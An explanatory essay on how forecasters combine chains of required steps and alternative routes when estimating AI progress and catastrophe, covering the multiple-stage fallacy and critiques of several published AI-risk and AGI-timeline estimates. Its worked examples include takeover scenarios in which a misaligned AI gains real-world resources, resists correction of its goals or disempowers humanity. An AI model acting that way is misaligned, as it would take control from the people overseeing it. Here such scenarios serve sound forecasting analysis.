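# Weighing many-routes arguments against chains of required steps in AI forecasting

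## What the two kinds of argument claim

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often split a large question into smaller ones and combine the answers, and two ways of doing this are common. A conjunctive argument holds that an outcome requires all of several steps to happen. Forecasters who argue this way usually multiply the probabilities of the steps and get a low number. A disjunctive argument holds that any one of several routes can lead to the outcome, so it fails to happen only if every route fails. Forecasters who argue this way usually get a high number. Both forms appear in forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and whether they will cause a catastrophe, and people who agree on most of the facts can reach very different probabilities because they chose different forms.

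### One question argued both ways

Suppose AI systems become able to do all the research that goes into improving AI. The standard reason to doubt that they would soon be able to do most other work too is that today's systems learn from enormous numbers of examples, which don't exist for most jobs.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a many-routes argument. Its author expects three phases: continued scaling until AI matches human AI researchers, then a "software intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves AI inside a data centre, then deployment across the economy. The last phase depends on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new job, and the essay lists four broad routes to matching humans at it. Developers could find better algorithms for training from scratch, extend in-context learning (where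 a model picks up a skill from material it is given, without retraining), have AI produce synthetic training data, or search for a new paradigm. The author is unsure about the first route but expects some combination to work, and guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that these same routes will not work. In Reed's view, AI systems get good at what they can practise, and AI companies lack the data for practising most things. Better sample efficiency does not help where the relevant data do not exist. Simulation and synthetic data do not help either, because an AI confined to a data centre cannot tell whether it is improving at a task it has never really faced, and because some of the information exists only once real customers or voters react. The same lack of data hinders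 the development of an algorithm for learning on the job, because its designers would need a varied set of real problems to test it on.

So the disagreement is only partly about how many routes there are. Forethought's author treats them as several chances, while Reed thinks one missing ingredient, contact with the real economy, blocks nearly all of them. The time limit also matters, because a route that takes ten years can support a forecast that transformation will happen eventually, but not that it will happen within a year. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a journalist's account of the dispute, finds that the two camps disagree more about when transformation will happen than about whether it will. One camp expects it to begin within months, while the other is thinking of five years, 20 years or longer.

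### Steps, routes and bottlenecks

A step is an event that must happen for the outcome to happen. A route is one way of achieving a step or an outcome, and one working route is enough. A bottleneck is a limit that stops progress unless at least one route past it works.

In a many-routes argument, each route must be sufficient on its own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) meets this requirement. It argues that an AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans through any of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, each of which would be enough alone. Forethought's phrase "some combination" is looser, because it also covers advances that are only sufficient together. If success takes both better in-context learning and better synthetic data, they are two steps along one route, and counting them as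 two routes inflates the forecast.

For steps, the rule of calculation is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B)

The bar means "given", so P(B | A) is the conditional probability of B given A, and the third factor is the probability of C given both A and B. The forum post *AI Doom Is Not (Only) Disjunctive* applies the rule to the first project that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human across most intellectual work. Its author puts 35% on the system pursuing goals in a way that would give it reason to take over if the goals were wrong. Given that, the author puts 25% on the developers failing to align it, or give it the goals they intended. The author then puts 75% on the system getting access to real-world resources, given the first two steps, and 80% on it being powerful enough to cause disaster, given all three.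 The product is 5.25%. Even with the much gloomier figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95%, it is only about 45%.

Each factor after the first should be the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Someone who estimates each step without considering the others, and then multiplies the estimates, is assuming that the steps are independent. If success at one step makes success at the next more likely, the product will be too low. This is one source of what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy.

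For independent routes, the easy thing to calculate is the chance that all of them fail:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Engineers use the same two formulas for machines. A George Mason University course page, *OM Calculating Reliability for Parallel and Serial Systems*, takes three components with reliabilities of 97%, 99% and 98%. A machine with the components in series needs all three and works about 94% of the time, while a machine with the same components in parallel needs only one and works 99.9994% of the time.

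Forecasters should be wary of that last figure because it assumes independence, which may not hold. TU Berlin's *System Reliability* gives the counterexample of components that share a power supply. *Product Rule*, a guide from the engineering software company PTC, takes the extreme case of two identical parts that always fail together. Such a pair behaves like a single part, so it is more reliable in series than the product formula suggests, and less reliable in parallel. Ignoring this kind of dependence also makes a chain of required steps look too unlikely and a set of alternative routes look too likely.

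The many-routes calculation can be corrected by applying the chain rule to the failures. The probability that every route fails is the probability that the first fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Subtracting that product from 1 gives the probability that at least one route succeeds. If Reed is right about data, the failure of better algorithms makes synthetic data more likely to fail too, and the second factor should be close to 1.

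### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

A forecaster who has a probability for every part, but doesn't know how the parts depend on each other, can still put a limit on the overall probability. A conjunction is at most as likely as its least likely step, because it can't happen without that step. A disjunction is at least as likely as its most likely route, because that route alone would be enough.

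The probabilities of individual events set both lower and upper limits on the chance that all of them happen, and on the chance that at least one does. If two events have probabilities of 70% and 80%, they fail to happen 30% and 20% of the time, so both happen at least 50% of the time. The chance of both is therefore between 50% and 70%, and it is 56% if the events are independent. The chance of at least one is between 80% and 100%, and it is 94% under independence. For three routes at 40% each, the chance that at least one works can be anything from 40% to 100%.

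Arguments about AI often rely on the first of these limits. The LessWrong post *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* grants that AGI could be dangerous in many ways, but points out that all of them require AGI and explosive self-improvement. Disaster by these routes can therefore be no more likely than AGI and explosive self-improvement both occurring, however many routes there are. The arithmetic is correct, but it lowers the forecast only if those presuppositions are themselves doubtful. A commenter fairly objected that the post had not specified the required conditions and so had shown only that the risk might be low.

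### The same outcome described both ways

That post also gives the example of Mary, who will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, thirsty, or in need of a coffee machine. Described this way, the purchase looks likely. It looks less likely when described as requiring that she have money, have some need, and find the shop open, even though Mary's situation is the same in both cases.

Another commenter gave the general rule, which goes back to the logician Augustus De Morgan: "not (A and B)" is the same claim as "not A, or not B". An argument that an outcome is conjunctive is therefore also an argument that its absence is disjunctive. For example, a project that needs five steps fails if any one of them fails. When an outcome can be reached by several routes, its absence is conjunctive, since all the routes must fail.

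Forecasts of AI catastrophe can treat either survival or ruin as the chain of required steps. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), lists things that must go right for humanity to survive AGI, including a workable plan for deploying it, a technical solution to alignment and a competent organisation in the lead. Failure at any of these steps leads to ruin, and Soares puts the probability of ruin above 90%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat destruction as the chain instead. They name four ways to survive: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, the AI systems have goals that spare us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Any one is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail.

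Soares holds that survival needs many things together, while the three philosophers hold that any one of four things would be enough. These are different claims about the world, and relabelling does not reconcile them. Each description also leaves something out. Soares concedes that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination, so good coordination may not be a required step. The philosophers list "alignment" as a single item, although achieving it could take most of what is on Soares's list.

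The form of an argument does not determine how probable its conclusion is. With a 50% chance for each way of surviving, given that the earlier ones have failed, Cappelen and colleagues get a 6.25% chance of destruction. With 10% for each, they get about 66%, although the argument is still fully conjunctive. Ten required steps at 99% each still leave a 90% chance of success. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a complementary point in a 2011 interview quoted in the LessWrong post: any prediction can be rephrased to sound like an endless string of conditions. Calling an outcome conjunctive describes how someone has argued about it, and the outcome may still be likely or unlikely.

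A disagreement can also look larger or smaller depending on whether it is described in terms of survival or destruction. A "strong optimist" who gives each way of surviving a 90% chance puts the chance of destruction at 0.01%, so the pessimist's 66% is 6,561 times higher. The paper mistakenly applies that ratio to the chance of survival, where the two estimates, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

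The same argument can be used against sceptics of rapid progress. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, another forum essay, argues that a plateau would happen only if several trends that have held steady for years all slowed sharply. This framing is reasonable, provided that nobody multiplies the chances of each trend slowing as if they were independent. If an end to the growth in investment would slow them all, a plateau is at least as likely as that one event.

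### The mixed form

Most real forecasts combine required steps with alternative routes. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives a simple example, a disaster that happens if two conditions both hold or if a third holds alone. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: more scale, new paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves itself. The pathways are routes because they can run in parallel, but each has possible bottlenecks.

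Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the mixture as a formula, where "doom" covers human extinction and permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over decision-making, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that initially good goals go wrong later and it resists correction. With all four at 50%, the probability of doom is 19%. Rearranging the formula as p₁p₂ × [1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)] shows two shared steps followed by two routes. At 50% each, the shared steps limit the probability of doom to 25%, no matter how many more ways there are for a ruling AI's goals to go wrong.

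The two kinds of argument also mix when a chain can be repeated. The author who gave the first AGI project a 5.25% chance of causing doom gives about 25% for all projects over time, because each new project is another chance for the chain to complete. If the projects were independent and equally risky, six would be enough to pass 25%, and fifty would raise the risk to 93%. The author expects a very large number of projects but keeps the estimate near 25%, arguing that the projects' outcomes are highly correlated and that alignment and monitoring should improve with practice.

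The most common way to combine the two kinds of argument in forecasts of AI progress is a series of bottlenecks with several routes past each. Suppose there are five bottlenecks, three routes past each, and a 40% chance that any given route works. If all the routes are independent, the chance of getting past one bottleneck is 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%, and the chance of getting past all five is 0.784⁵, about 30%. If the three routes past each bottleneck always succeed or fail together, but the bottlenecks are still independent of one another, three routes give no better chance than one, and the chance of getting past all five is 0.4⁵, about 1%.

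Extra routes raise the overall probability only if they are independent. A fourth independent route past each bottleneck would raise the 30% to 50%, and a fifth would raise it to 67%, but the 1% would stay the same if the added routes succeed or fail together with the existing ones. The result also depends heavily on the guess of 40% per route. With three independent routes past each bottleneck, 30% per route gives 12% overall, and 50% per route gives 51%.

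Dependence between the bottlenecks has the opposite effect. If whatever gets AI past one would get it past them all, five bottlenecks are no more likely to stop it than one.

| | Bottlenecks independent of one another | All bottlenecks passed or none |
|---|---|---|
| Three routes past each, independent | 30% | 78% |
| Three routes past each, succeeding or failing together | 1% | 40% |

Every cell uses the same 40% for every route, and even these four cases don't cover the full range of possible forecasts. The outcome would be certain if, at every bottleneck, one route always worked when the other two failed. It would be impossible if success at one bottleneck always meant failure at another. Without information about how the routes depend on one another, the fifteen route probabilities are compatible with any forecast from 0 to 100%.

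## The multiple-stage fallacy and the replies to it

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. His article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", set out six hurdles. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of clearing each one, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

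By March 2016 Trump had cleared the first four of Silver's six hurdles. Silver had put the remaining two at 50% each, which left Trump with a 25% chance. His chance on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, was 74%. Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy in a post that month and used this gap as his main example. He granted that a low forecast in August might have been reasonable, but he objected to the 25% because it meant that Trump would still be an underdog after clearing four hurdles.

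Trump's nomination alone can't show that the 2% estimate was wrong, since 2% events do sometimes happen. The market price is a better check, but it is imperfect because by March the bettors knew not only that Trump had got through four stages, but also how easily he had done it and which rivals were left.

Correcting the last two stages isn't enough to fix the forecast, though. If those stages together get the market's 74% and the first four stay at 50% each, the product is still only 4.6%. Silver later wrote, in an essay quoted on the community site MetaFilter under the heading *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. The first four stages would need to average between 61% and 67% to reach that range.

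### Yudkowsky's three faults

The first fault is failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones. Yudkowsky guesses that Silver imagined Trump collecting delegates in the spring but kept his own August beliefs about Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump win for months. Yudkowsky adds that knowing to do this only partly fixes the problem, because people change their minds less over a surprise they imagine than over one they live through.

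A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in August there is a 20% chance that Trump is a very strong candidate, who clears each stage with probability 90%, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, who clears each with probability 40%. Taken alone, every stage has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, which is 50%, just as Silver thought. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6%, but the correct answer is

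0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 11%

Each success makes it more likely that Trump is the strong candidate, so the conditional probabilities rise from stage to stage: 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83%, 87%. After four successes, his chance of clearing the last two is 72%, close to the market's figure. The example shows that someone can consistently give every stage 50% on its own, Trump 11% at the start, and Trump 72% after four stages. It doesn't show what Silver ought to have believed, because the inputs are picked to fit.

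The second fault is ignoring alternative routes. If there is more than one way to reach a stage, some of the listed steps aren't required. Yudkowsky thought this played little part in Silver's error, but Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a contested convention in the sixth. Winning a majority beforehand and winning a contested convention look more like two routes to the nomination than two steps towards it.

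A recent dispute about AI gives a clearer case. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction or takes control from humanity. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the stages leave out people using an obedient superintelligence for something horrific. Bentham's Bulldog had considered this danger separately and given it 8%. The 2.6% therefore covers only misaligned AI, and quoting it as the blogger's total for AI disasters would leave out the larger risk.

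The third fault is giving middling probabilities to every stage. People are reluctant to go near 0% or 100%, so a long enough list will make almost anything look improbable, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen the list. Yudkowsky thinks readers who have learned about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this mistake. The market's 74% for Trump's last two stages required roughly 90% for one and 80% for the other. Those numbers sound rash to anyone who has heard that things people call 90% likely often fail to happen.

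Suppose the true probability of some outcome is 90%, and a forecaster divides it into 24 stages. If they give each stage 95%, the total is only 0.95²⁴, or 29%, even though 95% seems generous. To get 90%, they would need to give each stage about 99.6%, which means one failure in roughly 230 instead of one in 20, and hardly anyone can judge probabilities that finely. A breakdown that needs numbers like these to give a sensible answer is probably a bad one. Its stages are likely to succeed or fail together, and the forecaster would do better with fewer of them.

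Pessimists can make this mistake too. Someone might argue that two dozen things change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that alignment has to survive all of them at the first attempt. If it has a 95% chance of surviving each change, humanity's chances are again 29%. By the same reasoning, image generators should never have worked, since they had to get hands, birds, composition and colour all right. In practice these problems were far from independent. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because developers could look at a bad picture and try again, while the pessimist's point is that nobody gets a second try with a superintelligence. That is a reason to think each of the 24 problems is hard, but it doesn't make them independent. Harms, who is himself very pessimistic, similarly warns that a forecaster who casually allows a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each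 year of a century ends up with a 63% chance of doom.

### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's other target was Jeff Kaufman's *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), which he called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Kaufman was deciding whether to pay about $300 a year for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He judged that it would be worth the money if the odds of revival were better than 1 in 33.

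The estimate lists 31 things that could go wrong. In the version Kaufman posted to LessWrong, *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, they combine to give an 86% chance of failure in getting frozen, 80% in staying frozen, 93% in being revived, and 5% for anything else. The overall chance of success is 1 in 567.

Kaufman answered the charges one by one in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), replying first that the estimate did condition on earlier steps, as a footnote in the original explained. The chance of the cryonics company going out of business, for instance, assumed that society had not collapsed. Kaufman also gave only a 5% chance that running a simulated person would be too expensive, because a civilisation that had completed the earlier steps would have cheap, powerful computers. Kaufman saw no alternative routes worth including, and put the chance of reviving the body itself, instead of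 scanning the brain and simulating it, at under 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic.

Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. Kaufman also conceded that the first version had given too much weight to its four catch-all entries marked "other", which together made up a 75% chance of failure. Removing them raises the estimated chance of success from 1 in 567 to about 1 in 150.

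The footnote doesn't fully answer the first charge either. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman's figures imply only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage both go well. If they did, it would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become big and successful, which would also make someone much more likely to develop the technology for revival. The commenter therefore thought that nine of the ten revival risks should be lower. Kaufman had tried to allow for such links between events, but it is hard to believe that anyone could do it properly for some thirty events in a row.

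Kaufman's reply about routes is more convincing, but it may dismiss one route too quickly. A chance of "under 0.1%" is not obviously negligible next to Kaufman's own estimate, which had fallen to 1 in 1,500, or about 0.07%, by 2012. If the 0.1% covers the whole route, that route might matter as much as the main one. Kaufman was right to ignore it if the 0.1% covers only the revival step, because that figure still has to be multiplied by the chance of getting frozen and staying frozen.

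The 2012 figure comes from *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, for which Kaufman took five other people through a revised list of 24 questions. Their estimates of the chance of success ranged from 1 in 44 to 65%. To end at 65%, the most optimistic of them must have averaged about 98% per question, so a long list doesn't have to produce a low estimate if people are willing to use high numbers.

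The exercise also showed where Kaufman and the others differed most, which six people comparing only their overall guesses could easily have missed. After reading a neuroscientist's comments, Kaufman put 95% on current freezing methods failing to preserve enough of the brain. The others gave between 0% and 60%. If Kaufman had accepted the 33% given by the next most pessimistic person overall, Kaufman's overall estimate would have risen from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 110. This disagreement is about biology, and none of the faults Yudkowsky described explains it.

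Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, he called the list a trick and wrote that he could make cryonics look almost certain to work by lumping the failures together and splitting up the ways to succeed. Another commenter calculated that if people refuse to go above 99% for any step, the probability of completing a hundred steps can't exceed 37%. If they refuse to go below 1% for any route, the probability that at least one of a hundred independent routes works can't be less than 63%. The second case is the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster reaches a misleadingly high probability by adding up overestimated routes.

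### Correlated stages or missing routes

A LessWrong post, *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), argues that people who warn about the fallacy put too much weight on missing routes. According to the post, these usually matter little because the outcome often nearly implies the steps. For example, AI can hardly take over unless somebody has built it. The post argues that the bigger error is underestimating how strongly the stages are correlated, which forecasters do even when they try to condition each stage on the earlier ones.

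One reason is that a single habit of thought can influence several estimates. A person who thinks that change in many fields comes in sudden jumps tends to expect both that alignment will be hard and that a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over. If someone who doubts both claims imagines that alignment has turned out to be hard, they should start to question the outlook behind both doubts, but people usually revise only the particular claim.

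The author's other reason is that forecasters are often arguing with someone. If the other side expected each stage to happen and you didn't, each success is evidence that they understand something you don't, even if you can't tell what. The post compares this to a trader who loses money betting on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for the bets were unrelated, because the losses suggest that the market judges stocks better than the trader does.

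This argument is good when a clear rival has a record of being right. The trader can look up the market's price for Boeing and defer to it. An AI forecaster has to work out whose view an early success supports, and a success that everyone expected doesn't favour any one view. The post also offers a theorem that idealised reasoners become almost certain of a simple source's next statement once enough of its earlier statements have turned out true. But that result holds in the limit, and a chain of six steps may be far too short for it to apply.

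As evidence, the author used reviewers' estimates for a 2021 report on power-seeking AI by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. Each reviewer had put probabilities on the steps in the report's argument. Reviewers who gave one step a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too, more often than chance would explain on a simple test. The author tells readers to put almost no trust in this result. The test treats the correlations as independent, which they aren't, and the author had to leave out one reviewer and fit another's differently structured estimates into the same stages.

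The reviewers were already supposed to give each step's probability conditional on the earlier steps, so the correlations show only that some reviewers were gloomier than others throughout, not that any reviewer's later numbers were too low. The correlations are still a reason not to average the reviewers' numbers step by step. If one reviewer gives each of five steps 90% and another gives each 10%, the averages are all 50% and their product is 3%, while the average of the two reviewers' overall answers is about 30%.

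### Whether the method is biased

Defenders of staged estimates are right that the chain rule is a theorem. If the outcome requires every step and every conditional probability is right, the product is right too. Splitting a step in two doesn't change the result, because the probabilities of the two halves multiply to the original number. When a staged estimate misleads, the forecaster has either included a step that wasn't required or set a conditional probability too low. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" obscures this and lets people dismiss an estimate for having stages without finding anything wrong with it. Kaufman had some reason to feel that his estimate was dismissed this way.

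Yudkowsky thinks people consistently put bad numbers into the formula, which would make it a bad tool even though it is valid. He writes that he has never reasoned in this style and doesn't recommend it. His claim about people in general is much stronger than saying that Silver made a mistake, and the evidence for it is thin. His post offers two examples. He picked the first after the estimate had proved wrong, and nobody yet knows the answer to the second. *Multiple stages of fallacy* also takes the view that such estimates come out too low, but admits that its author has seen no good evidence of a systematic bias.

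The evidence for the method is not much better. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used it all the time and did not remember anyone thinking it inaccurate, but this is only one person's memory. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* Kaufman gives the example of a "conversion funnel", in which a business estimates the share of people who get through each step towards a goal such as a purchase, then multiplies. Kaufman reports that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. That is no doubt true, but a business can count how many customers get through each step, and nobody can do that for cryonics or an AI takeover.

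Another objection was that people are usually overconfident, so warnings against underconfidence are misplaced. In this case, however, underconfidence about each stage produces overconfidence about the outcome. Silver gave Trump a seemingly modest 50% chance at each of six stages, which together imply 98% confidence that he would lose.

### Checking a particular chain

The first check is whether each step is required, meaning that the outcome could not happen if the step failed. If the outcome could still happen, the product of the steps' probabilities is only a lower limit, and the forecaster has to add the probability of reaching the outcome another way.

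The next check is to compare the later probabilities with those the forecaster would have given if the earlier steps had never come up. If they are the same, there should be a reason. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 70% chance that ordinary training will produce aligned AI and, if it doesn't, a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods will. He says that he did condition on the earlier stages, and that his case is unlike Silver's, where passing the early stages obviously made the later ones more likely. Harms replies that telling yourself you have conditioned doesn't protect you from the fallacy. The matching numbers do need an explanation, because the failure of ordinary training would be some evidence that alignment is hard, which would make the other methods less likely to work too.

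In a written exchange with Soares, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith suggests that when several steps depend on the same fact, it helps to make that fact a premise. If the steps in a forecast about Trump all depended on whether he was an effective campaigner, a forecaster should put a probability on that and then estimate his chances in each case, as in the example with the strong and weak candidates. Sometimes the steps share no such fact, as in Carlsmith's example of a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Those steps are close to independent, so the forecaster should multiply their probabilities and accept the tiny answer.

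Repeating the estimate with a different number of steps is also a useful check. Soares warns that someone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. An estimate that changes like that reflects little besides the number of steps. Soares tested himself on a short and a long version of Carlsmith's argument and got 77% with three steps and 69% with six. He took the difference as a sign that his conditional probabilities were still too low.

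Soares's main advice is to build a second chain for the opposite outcome by asking afresh what survival would require. Restating the first chain as a list of ways for it to fail doesn't check it, because 5% for catastrophe just becomes 95% for survival. In Soares's illustration, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets 22.5% for survival. Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without all three, so this chain has to pass the first check as well. But a forecaster who gets 5% for catastrophe from one chain and 22.5% for survival from the other has left 72.5% unaccounted for, so at least one of the chains must be wrong.

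## AI forecasts built as chains of required steps

### Transformative AGI by 2043

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest whose questions included how likely AGI was to arrive by January 2043. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated 0.4%. Both worked on AI, Ari Allyn-Feuer at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They still expected enormous progress by 2043 and thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

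The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already deployed at scale. They set the price limit at $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work, including robot bodies and a share of the training costs. This definition excludes an AI as intelligent as any human if it costs too much to run, as well as robots that could do most manual work but cost more than low-paid workers.

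The table below lists their ten steps and the probability of each, given that the earlier steps occur. The last column shows what the overall probability would be if the step in that row were certain.

| Step | Probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 0.7% |
| AI learns skills faster than humans do | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
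| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 0.7% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 0.9% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.6% |
| AI systems don't themselves cause a delay | 90% | 0.4% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.6% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

No single step explains the low total. Removing the running-cost step, which has by far the lowest probability, raises the total to only 2.5%, and removing all five derailment steps instead raises it to only 1.1%. The total would reach 10% if every step had a probability of about 79%.

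The 16% estimate for running costs already allows for more than one way to succeed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expect hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years, so AI would have to use much less computation than the brain. They think it might, but that early versions could need more. They give an 80% chance that the computation required is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. Combining that range with their range for hardware gives 16%.

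### The defence of the ten steps

The paper acknowledges that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated" to be low. It considers two possible errors, missing parallel paths and failing to condition each probability on the earlier steps, and denies making either.

They say their steps are generic enough to allow for parallel paths. "Someone invents the algorithms" covers any algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. The only route they more or less rule out is computing on something other than semiconductor transistors made in expensive factories. They compare technology to a foggy forest in which boulders block some of the paths. One open path is enough, so a forecaster who has seen many blocked ones can't conclude that there is no way through. Keeping the steps generic is a good answer to the objection that the forecast bets on one method within a step, but not to the objection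 that AI could skip a step altogether.

Their defence on conditioning is stronger. They assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI builds chip factories and power plants much faster than today's, and Sanders said that their figure for chip production would otherwise have been far below 46%. They also allow for success at one step making later steps harder. For example, if the United States invented AGI, Russia might fear for its economy and military standing and be more likely to lash out, and regulation would become more likely as people began to fear for their jobs. Some of the later probabilities should therefore fall after an earlier success, whereas in Silver's forecast about Trump each success should have raised them.

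The conditioning isn't complete, though. The estimate for depressions starts from a rate of one every 200 years, or about a 10% chance in 20 years, and assumes that half of those would delay AGI past 2043. A commenter pointed out that a world about to automate most of its work should be less prone to a depression than the historical average. The objection is reasonable, but it barely changes the forecast, since removing the step altogether only raises the total from 0.40% to 0.42%.

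A more serious problem is that the chain includes five kinds of event that could slow AI down and none that could speed it up. A war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips, but it might also make governments spend far more on AI. The same commenter estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that an invasion would make transformative AI more likely. An estimate for war should include both effects, but the chain can include only the slowdown.

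Sanders replied to a similar criticism that the percentages are the chances of avoiding wars and pandemics bad enough to delay AGI past 2043, not of avoiding them altogether. They expect most wars and pandemics not to cause that much delay. They still allow for a fair amount of delay because they think AGI, if it comes by 2043 at all, will probably come shortly before then. That is reasonable, but it makes the derailment figures depend on pessimism about the technology. Someone who expects the technical steps to be finished by 2033 should also raise the probabilities of avoiding derailment, since a five-year delay would then not push AGI past 2043.

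### Steps that AI might do without

One critic told Sanders that the forecast was unnecessarily conjunctive, citing its requirement that AI learn faster than humans. The critic argued that learning at human speed should be enough, since people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years and can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours. Developers can also run thousands of copies of an AI at once and pool what they learn. Sanders agreed that human speed would be enough if AGI already existed, but replied that an AGI invented in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every job. Some jobs also depend on slow feedback from real people. Companies very rarely hire a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however clever the candidate.

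The critic also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could manage with existing robot bodies, because the quality of robot needed depends on the quality of the AI. Sanders thought existing bodies weren't good enough for most jobs, even with a human-level mind in control. Plenty of intelligent people would be happy to operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, but almost nobody hires them. This is good evidence about robots controlled by human-level minds, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable AI could do with the same hardware, or how quickly it could design something better.

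The critic's broader point was that several of the steps can compensate for one another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and cheaper chips make up for inefficient algorithms. Suppose a project succeeds if the sum of five independent, normally distributed scores is above average. Its chance of success is one half, but a forecaster who requires each score to be above its own average will get 1 in 32. Conditioning each step on the earlier ones doesn't fix this, because the forecaster still treats every helpful factor as necessary.

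Sanders answered that the paper doesn't make this mistake with chips, because it estimates how hard production would be across a wide range of computing needs and then averages the results. The paper does this. He also said that needing 10 to 100 times less computation would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16% for running costs. Even adding 20 points would raise the total only from 0.4% to 0.9%.

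The trade-offs among the other steps are harder to defend. If AI automated research and development, it could work on robots, chips and faster ways of learning, so these steps would not be independent. One success would make all of them much more likely. Sanders agreed that the rate of AI self-improvement was probably the biggest source of disagreement, but doubted that automated research would speed up progress that much. If AI did half the work of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees, they could do the work of 800, which Sanders thought useful but not revolutionary. AI researchers who cost as much as human ones might change little, since companies could already hire many more clever people but choose not to. Even very cheap ones would need computers for their experiments. The 0.4% estimate therefore depends on how fast AI is assumed to improve AI, although none of the ten steps covers this.

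### How the steps stand in December 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the algorithms step only a 60% chance, partly because AI in 2023 still struggled with walking, driving, radiology and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. That estimate looks too low, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

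The same progress is weaker evidence about fast learning. A computer can easily check a program or a proof, much as it can check who has won a game of Go. The doubts about fast learning concern work more like driving, where practice is slow and mistakes have serious consequences. Reed raises the same objection to forecasts of a rapid transformation of the economy.

Today's models use a tiny fraction of the paper's estimate of the brain's computation, so its figure for running costs looks pessimistic, unless the tasks that AI still can't do need far more computation. The boom in data centres makes it more likely that chip and power production will grow enough. The robot step still requires cheap machines in huge numbers, which better software doesn't directly provide.

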